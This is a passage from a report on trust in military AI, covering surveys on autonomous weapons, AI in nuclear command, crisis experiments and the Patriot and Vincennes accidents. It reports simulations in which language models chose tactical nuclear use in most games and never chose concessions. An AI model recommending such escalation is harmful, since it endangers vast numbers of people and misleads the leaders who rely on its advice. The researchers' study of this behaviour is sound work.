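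Those who refused to use the weapons in the first scenario gave mainly moral reasons. Of these 107 people, 51 said it was against human dignity for machines to kill, 31 said machines could not be held responsible and 13 mentioned technical failure. The Americans who rejected the autonomous drone worried mostly about mistakes. The difference may be cultural, or it may come from the method. The Japanese respondents had to pick one reason from a list that mentioned dignity, after reading a scenario that had already fixed the number of deaths. The people most worried about deaths may have switched to supporting the weapons' use, so that those who still refused had mostly moral objections.

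Arai and Matsumoto analyzed only 445 of their 1,200 responses, excluding people who had not understood the definition of the weapons or had not answered carefully. This makes the answers more reliable but less representative of a public that knows little about the subject.

### Weapons that a rival is developing

Threat can change people's opinions of a weapon even if they learn nothing new about it. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. The questions did not mention accuracy or civilian casualties, so the additional supporters were probably worried about falling behind.

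*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, tested experimentally how competition affects support for autonomous weapons. Support rose among people who read that rivals were already developing the weapons, and also among those who read that allies were. Allies' weapons are not a threat, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may also have taken other countries' decisions as a sign that the weapons work or that responsible governments find them acceptable. Reading about these programs did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, and people can want their country to match its rivals while still preferring that no country have the weapons.

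American polls from 2026 show how much responses depend on which part of this view the question raises. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), only 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, with support at 35 percent among Republicans and 16 percent among Democrats. The most popular answer, at 49 percent, was research without deployment, a middle option that the Gallup question did not offer. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 75 percent agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. That statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no rival or drawback.

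### Shallow opposition or a suppressed moral objection

One reading of these experiments is that opposition to autonomous weapons is shallow, because people know little about them, imagine robots running amok, and change their minds once they learn that the weapons are accurate or that an adversary has them. Carpenter's reading is that people have a moral objection, but the scenarios suppress it by giving only casualty figures and military advantages, which encourages people to decide on those alone.

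Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a way to move past this choice. Drawing on two surveys of Americans, they classify people's reasoning by whether it involves moral conviction and by whether it concerns the weapon's inherent nature or its results. That gives four kinds of reasoning, which might sound like this:

| | Concern with the weapon itself | Concern with results |
|---|---|---|
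| **Moral conviction** | "A machine must never decide to kill a person." | "We must use whichever weapon kills fewer civilians." |
| **No moral conviction** | "I don't like the idea of giving up control." | "It's worth having if it wins battles." |

They found that moral conviction was common, opponents had varied reasons, and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A person in the upper right cell will oppose an inaccurate autonomous weapon and support an accurate one without changing principles, so switching sides is not a sign of a shallow opinion.

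When Carpenter asked people in 2013 to explain their views in their own words, supporters of autonomous weapons rarely gave humanitarian reasons. They spoke of national self-interest and of protecting "our troops", she wrote for Good Authority. Horowitz's early scenarios appealed to the same motives, so Carpenter could fairly argue that they measured how far self-interest overrides conscience. But the participants in the Nigerian scenario switched because the autonomous drone was less likely to kill foreign civilians, which is hard to describe as self-interest overriding conscience.

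The third who kept the human pilot are better evidence for a principled objection, though some of them may instead have doubted the figures, as many of the Japanese respondents apparently did. The best guess from the present evidence is that a minority of people reject autonomous weapons however accurate they are, while a larger group opposes them because it expects them to kill more civilians. The 61 percent in the Ipsos polls includes both groups.

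Better experiments could measure the two groups directly. Researchers could offer each person a series of choices in which the autonomous weapon becomes steadily safer, and record where the person switches, if at all. Asking participants how safe they think each weapon is would separate those who disbelieve the safety figures from those who accept them and still refuse. Jungherr and colleagues used three statements that covered only objections of principle. They note that testing for the other kind of objection would require questions that vary the weapon's performance, its legality, the harm to civilians and the strategic consequences.

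An experiment could test whether scenarios suppress moral objections by giving some participants only the accuracy figures and others the same figures with the argument that machines should not kill. If opposition returned in the second group, that would support Carpenter's explanation. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether the new opinions last. Rosendorf and colleagues contacted their participants a month later, but asked about dignity, not the drones.

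In three experiments with a representative American sample, Zwald and colleagues varied how much autonomy the weapon had. Because they asked about support for using force, their design can show whether autonomy makes people reconsider the attack as well as the weapon.

### Two ways the stakes can rise

Higher stakes can mean that more civilians would die in a mistaken attack, or that a country would suffer more without the weapon. Surveys fairly consistently find more support for autonomous weapons when stakes are higher in the second sense. Americans became more supportive when other countries were developing the weapons, and Japanese respondents became more supportive when their own country was at war. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz, Kahn and others, support was also higher for weapons used in a mission important to national security. Greater stakes seem to make people more willing to use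 the weapon when they see it as a way to avoid a disaster.

The effect of endangering more civilians on opposition to autonomous weapons should depend on which weapon people believe is more accurate. Suppose a strike on a misidentified building kills everyone inside, and the risk of misidentification is 15 percent with a human pilot and 10 percent with an autonomous drone. If 4 civilians are inside, the drone saves an average of 0.2 more lives per strike than the pilot would (5 percent of 4), and if 40 are inside, it saves 2 more.

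How a person responds to the larger number depends on the kind of objection they have. Someone who thinks letting a machine decide is as bad as losing one life would choose the pilot when 4 civilians are inside and the machine when 40 are. Someone who counts each death caused by a machine as 20 percent worse than one caused by a human would choose the machine in both cases, because the objection grows at the same rate as the benefit. Someone who counts it as 60 percent worse would choose the pilot in both cases, as would someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill.

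Now suppose instead that people share the beliefs of the 300 Americans who estimated the risks themselves, at 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the pilot. The autonomous drone would then kill an average of 0.7 more civilians than the pilot when 4 are inside and 7 more when 40 are. The same person would therefore oppose autonomy more when more civilians were in danger. This could explain why people say they are warier of AI when more lives are at risk, yet accept it in experiments that describe it as safer. None of these experiments varied the number of civilians at risk while keeping the accuracy of both weapons the same, so this prediction is still untested.

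### How campaigners and governments have used public opinion

Campaigners have timed their polls to coincide with diplomatic talks. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In November 2019, as a meeting opened in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reported that almost three in four respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning the weapons. The talks stalled a year later when states could not agree on a programme of work. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) then used the 28-country Ipsos survey to call for negotiations, saying public concern was "telling political leaders to act now".

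American defence officials have emphasized the danger of falling behind. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) pointed out that the Gallup poll's results resembled how these officials describe competition with China. Officials may have persuaded the public, or both may be responding to the same worry, and the poll cannot show which.

Government policy does not simply follow either kind of result. In 2024, the Japanese government said it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons and that they should not be approved internationally, according to Arab News' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Two years earlier, more of Arai and Matsumoto's respondents had been willing to use the weapons than to refuse them. The majorities in the Ipsos polls also changed little between 2018 and early 2021, while the negotiations made no progress. Rosendorf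 and colleagues blame the deadlock on a growing split between states interested in the technology and those worried about its effects on civilians.

GIGA (2026), a German research institute, wrote that no binding international law yet governed autonomous weapons, although armed forces were using them in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments at the UN talks in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

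Public support for those rules may depend on how governments justify them. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that a ban justified only by the risk of accidents could lose support if autonomous weapons become better than humans at telling civilians from combatants. They recommend that campaigners also make the moral argument. A rival's progress seems less likely to weaken public support for an agreement, since the Americans who read about other countries' weapons wanted their own country to have them but were no less willing to limit them by agreement.

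## Nuclear weapons and crisis decisions

Governments still disagree about binding rules for autonomous weapons, but they mostly agree, at least officially, that a machine should not decide to use a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised this in some form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 96 percent of the national security practitioners they asked supported such a limit, more than supported any other limit in the study.

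This seems to fit the idea that people trust AI least where the stakes are highest. But AI could do more in nuclear forces than decide whether to launch. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems so they can process more information faster.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

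Nuclear command consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. AI could have four roles in it:

| Role | What the AI does | What people still do | How a mistake could lead to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early warning** | Detects missile launches in sensor data | Judge whether the alarm is real | Leaders retaliate for an attack that never happened |
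| **Analysis of options** | Sorts intelligence and lists possible responses | Choose a response | The list leaves out a safer option |
| **Recommendation** | Advises one response | Accept or reject the advice | Leaders under stress follow bad advice |
| **Launch authority** | Orders a launch when preset conditions occur | Design the system and switch it on | Weapons fire before anyone can correct the error |

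Early-warning systems used computers long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that automation bias could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error.

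The Soviet Union also came close to automating launch authority with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and got no response from the leadership, it would have transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who would still have made the final decision. Historians disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

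A very accurate early-warning system can still deserve little trust. A system might detect every attack and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a million days will bring about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who disbelieves an alarm will be right about 99 percent of the time. In a crisis, the daily chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand. A million such days would bring about 1,000 real alarms and 100 false ones, so an alarm would probably be real.

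How much trust a warning deserves depends on the political situation as well as the sensors. Nobody knows the true figures, and developers would have to train an AI system on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones.

### An experiment modelled on the 1983 false alarm

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's thesis summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to look at 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

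Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. These were the results:

| Group | Experience in the first four crises | Launched a strike in the fifth |
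|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | Indicators only | 8.8% |
| **Reliable AI** | Reasonable AI assessments each time | 31.4% |
| **Fallible AI** | One clearly excessive AI warning | 9.1% |

This looks like automation bias, because the AI assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could see for themselves. Participants generally launched once they put the risk of an enemy attack above about 61 percent, so those who accepted the AI's figure of 67 percent do not seem to have launched out of recklessness.

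The evidence is thin, however. The percentages and the total imply that 11 of 35 people launched with the reliable AI and 3 of 34 without AI. The result depends on about eight people, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about 5 to 41 percentage points. The study tested only one crisis, and 68 percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao notes that no group received advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to AI specifically.

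The group that saw the AI fail launched about as rarely as the group without AI, so Tao recommends showing operators simulated failures during training. But the AI's warning in the fifth crisis was false, so ignoring it was the right choice. Participants who had lost trust in the system after one error, like the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, might have ignored a true warning too. Testing this would require a crisis in which the AI detects a real danger that is not obvious from the indicators.

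Nearly a third of one group followed a bad recommendation despite the prospect of nuclear war. Every crisis in the experiment involved nuclear war, however, so the results do not show whether people defer less when more is at stake. Real leaders might check more carefully and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, face thousands of indicators and perhaps have years of good experience with the system, all of which could increase automation bias.

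### What experts did with an AI weapon

Experts have played a more detailed crisis game, though without nuclear options. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president as Chinese militia boats harassed an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

The carrier group had a new AI defence system that could select targets and fire by itself or leave the firing to a human. Full autonomy would make it 25 to 30 percent more effective because it would fire faster. Some teams read that it assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others read that it did so 95 to 99 percent of the time. The researchers also varied whether the crew had basic or extensive training with it.

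Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. This is surprising because the less accurate system would make at least three times as many errors as the other, and probably many more. In Lushenko's survey, precision was among the features that most affected officers' trust. The experts may have been thinking mainly about whether to open fire at all, which matters more than who aims. They may also have felt that no stated accuracy was enough to judge a system that had never been used in a crisis.

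The study could also have missed a moderate effect. With 24 teams in each accuracy group, a difference of less than about 28 percentage points in the share of teams choosing a given option could easily be due to chance.

In the second half of the game, the president had switched on the system regardless of the teams' advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. The teams' responses now depended on whether China seemed intent on escalating or calming the situation. Every team faced the same AI error, so the game cannot show whether experts would have reacted differently if sailors had made it. The game also involved an AI weapon rather than an AI adviser, so it doesn't show how experts treat AI advice.

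Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI language models play the same game. The human experts were somewhat more reluctant than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to use the AI weapon, choosing less often to let it pick targets for a human to fire at.

### How much trust a model's advice would deserve

Two newer simulations tested what language models recommend in nuclear crises. The results help to show whether leaders should follow this advice, but not whether they would, because neither simulation had human players.

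In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used at least tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent, and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

Time limits had a large effect on one model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which could account for some of the difference.

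Jensen and colleagues found far more restraint. They asked eight models to choose among five responses in 76 escalation scenarios, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Payne's models had more opportunities to escalate because games averaged about 16 turns, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each of 16 turns would lead to it in only about 28 percent of games. It probably matters more that Payne's models were playing to defeat a rival that was also escalating.

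Jensen and colleagues also tested whether models answer differently when the stakes rise. They added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and no model did so significantly less often. Either the greater danger or the suggestion to strike could have caused the increase, because both were added together.

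The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who saw only one of those answers could not tell how easily it could have been different. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

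These results give leaders good reason to be sceptical of nuclear advice from the models studied. They may not apply to models released since, or to a military system, which would have its own data and instructions.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

People can also distrust an adversary's AI, which may benefit the adversary. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* on two samples of the British public, with about 800 and 1,060 people, and on 117 members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO, which includes Estonia and Britain, responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when it detects NATO's response.

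The effects of automating the threat were as follows:

| Outcome | First public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO responds** | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| **Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use** | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |
| **Willingness to defy the threat** | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Lower: support fell by about 9 points |

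The public thought the automated system more likely both to carry out the threat and to launch by mistake. These beliefs are consistent because both assume that no human could stop the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz based their prediction on a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

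The first version told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second public survey left out that statement. Automation still made the threat seem more credible and accidents more likely, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat.

MPs did not think automation made an attack or an accident noticeably more likely, yet they were less willing to defy an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. They may not have rated accidents as more likely because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it.

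The participants were the targets of a threat rather than the people who would own the system, so the experiment does not show whether Russians would trust it. The results do suggest that distrust of AI may not discourage a government from automating its nuclear weapons. If foreigners fear that a machine will make a terrible mistake, the threat may become more useful to that government. Automation also endangers the government, since an accident could bring retaliation.

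### Secure states and vulnerable states

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, matters most. A state with submarines that would survive a first strike can wait and check a warning, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes has more reason to want AI that speeds up detection or launch, even if the AI is unreliable.

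In a simple calculation, let F be the harm from retaliating against a false alarm, M the harm from waiting when the attack is real, and q the chance that the alarm is real. Launching does an average harm of (1 − q)F and waiting does an average harm of qM, so launching seems better only when q is greater than F / (F + M).

For a vulnerable state that considers the two errors equally bad, that threshold is 50 percent. A secure state loses much less by waiting because it can still retaliate later. If its M is one-ninth of F, its threshold is 90 percent. The thresholds differ even though both states would be risking a nuclear war. As in the warship example, raising the harm from both errors in proportion does not change the threshold, so high stakes alone do not make a state cautious.

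The calculation leaves out moral limits on killing millions of people, which may restrain leaders whatever the balance of risks. It also treats the chance of a real attack as known, but an unreliable AI could make leaders believe they had passed the threshold when they had not.

#### How trust may change over time

Horowitz also expects the risk to change as AI matures. At first, enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust a system less than its performance justifies. For example, Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles despite having access to better designs. With more experience, trust becomes better calibrated.

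Too little trust can also be dangerous in nuclear command. AI that processes warnings faster could give leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false, but only if they are willing to use it. Horowitz adds, however, that slightly too little trust in a missile-warning system might help protect against automation bias.

#### How well the argument fits the evidence

The American case fits both Horowitz's explanation and the simpler claim that high stakes produce caution. The United States has secure nuclear forces, and its officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, as his argument predicts. But when the US Air Force decided to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber, the general in charge said that he liked having a human in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions, which sounds like a response to the stakes themselves.

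The behavior of less secure states is the better test, since an error would be similarly terrible for them. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate. So far the evidence is mostly statements. North Korea has not committed to human control, but Pakistan has endorsed it and urged other nuclear states to do the same. Israel has not committed to it either, though Horowitz does not list it among the vulnerable states.

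Russia is harder to explain by doubt about a second strike. It has announced an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle called Poseidon, although outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. But Russia also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so it may not doubt its ability to retaliate. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in automation to its conventional forces, which are weaker than those of the United States and make it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it is a different cause, and the argument becomes harder to disprove if either cause can explain automation.

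The experiment on automated threats raises another difficulty. A state confident in its second strike has one less reason to automate its nuclear weapons, but it could still do so to frighten an opponent into backing down. Horowitz himself discusses a further motive: authoritarian leaders may prefer machines to soldiers who could disobey them.

AI could also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. Sensor networks might help one state track another's missile submarines, and drones might follow its mobile launchers. A state that feels secure today could then become more willing to automate. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon be good enough to make a first strike safe, because the attacker would have to find and hit many moving targets at once. But leaders could become more willing to automate even if they only feared that such a strike was possible.

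The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a three-way competition in which each power is adding AI to its nuclear infrastructure "at speed". This counts against the idea that the stakes keep AI out of nuclear systems altogether. It is weaker evidence against Horowitz, who predicts only that secure states will avoid dangerous uses of AI. He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

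### Promises to keep humans in control

The seven states' promises differ in how much they cover. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording:

| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **United States** | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (reaffirmed in 2026) |
| **United Kingdom and France** | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States) |
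| **China** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| **Russia** | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in nuclear weapons (2026) |
| **India** | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| **Pakistan** | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use; has also endorsed human control of actions critical to informing them |

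All of these rule out, or seem to rule out, giving a machine launch authority. The American, British and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which would include early warning and recommendations. Pakistan accepted the same principle by endorsing the outcome document of a 2024 summit on responsible military AI. Even this broader wording allows AI in these roles if humans stay involved.

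The states have not agreed on what human control means. Russia has opposed including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it, while Pakistan uses the phrase in its commitment. The UN General Assembly addressed the issue in a resolution of 1 December 2025. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) describes the resolution as an effort to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

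Governments seem to set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons than for others. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the United States affirms human "control" in nuclear decisions but advocates human "judgement" in the use of conventional weapons. Similarly, the war college officers Lushenko studied trusted AI least in strategic decisions that machines supervised.

The United States and China have recently extended their agreement on military AI beyond nuclear weapons, though only in general terms. At a September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and they met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions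 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient" and warns of automation bias in leaders under stress. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

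Participants in Tao's study had some of this protection but little time. Nearly a third of those with the reliable AI still followed its false warning.

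## Two air defence accidents: Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

No lives were at risk in the experiments described so far, but crews of the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have made similar decisions in combat. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that crew members had reported as descending, although the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. At first sight, the Patriot crews seem to have trusted their system too much and the Vincennes crew too little, the same two errors that the aircraft identification experiment counted. Both systems used rules that engineers had written, not machine learning, so the accidents are better evidence of how crews behave than of how today's AI fails.

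### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's task in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait began to descend, and its path matched the pattern that Patriot's computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles. The pattern was very broad because engineers had based it on the many types in use worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an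 anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to the coded query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The crew lacked almost every check that could have corrected the computer's error. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, though a transponder without power would probably not have answered that either. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Waiting might have helped, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained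 crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognizing false alarms.

Official accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide and on which causes mattered most. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The accounts may be measuring from different moments. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributing factors. If the crew did what the Army had taught them, another Patriot crew would probably have fired too.

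In April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the computer classified the plane as a ballistic missile. Less is publicly known about this case, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

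#### Training and default settings

A 2002 Army manual told crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Having a human in the loop did not help because the person had little reason or ability to disagree. Hawley (2017) wrote that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

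Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed these faults and that operator training had not included the warnings about them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and to train them with what its own investigators called "rote drills". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing which said that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened their trust in it.

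The crews' experience would have given them little reason for doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot crews shot down two aircraft, or 0.005 percent of sorties. But American crews fired on 11 targets, nine of them real missiles, so 2 in 11 engagements were mistakes. As with nuclear early warning, even rare errors can make up a large share of alarms when real attacks are also rare. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft.

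These figures cannot show how often crews caught a misclassification and held fire, because such cases don't lead to inquiries. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, has the same limitation because its case studies are the Patriot accidents, Iran Air Flight 655 and two other airliner shootdowns. Such cases can show how trust leads to a disaster, but not whether crews that trust their systems do worse overall. The same readiness to fire may have helped Patriot crews engage all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

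### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew of the Vincennes had reason to fear an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

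Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports and memories:

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | A transponder code of the type airliners use, but no aircraft type | An F-14 sending a military code |
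| **Altitude** | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when hit | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| **Speed** | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

The crew misidentified Flight 655 because an operator misread a machine. About three minutes after takeoff, the operator reported a military code that Iranian F-14s had used. The equipment for querying transponders received signals from a distance that the operator had to adjust by hand, and it had stayed set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions probably carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed it to Flight 655, and another sailor labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large display in front of the captain. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but the aircraft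 remained labelled as an F-14.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. A sailor then began reporting that it was descending, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake, that the sailor may have called out only the shrinking distance, which others heard as altitude, or swapped the two numbers. The crew's memories don't show which explanation is right. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell into the sea, about half a minute after the first missile hit.

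The large display could not show altitude, so the captain, busy with the gunboats, depended on an air warfare adviser. The adviser could have checked a small readout on the console but didn't, and later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain had held fire once, at 20 miles, because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals expected of a fighter. At about 10 miles, after radio warnings went unanswered, the captain fired.

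#### Disagreements about the cause

The first public account contained the same errors as the ship's reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at over 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty contradicted each of these claims.

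Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and not answering. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. According to Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655*, some later analysts have blamed reckless and aggressive behavior by American commanders and the captain. If they are right, the crew's trust in Aegis was only one of the causes.

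The warnings are disputed too. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* cites an International Civil Aviation Organization report that the ship used the wrong frequency and addressed a nonexistent F-14. Fogarty's timeline records warnings on both the military and civilian distress frequencies, but he accepted that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and that the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency during the climb.

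The investigation does not support the claim by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The civilian-type code did not prove that the plane was an airliner, because military aircraft could also send it and Iranian ones had been seen doing so on commercial routes. Aegis gave the crew accurate data but no recommendation to hold fire. Fogarty concluded only that the captain "might not have engaged" if the system's data had been his sole source of information.

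### Army and Navy practice

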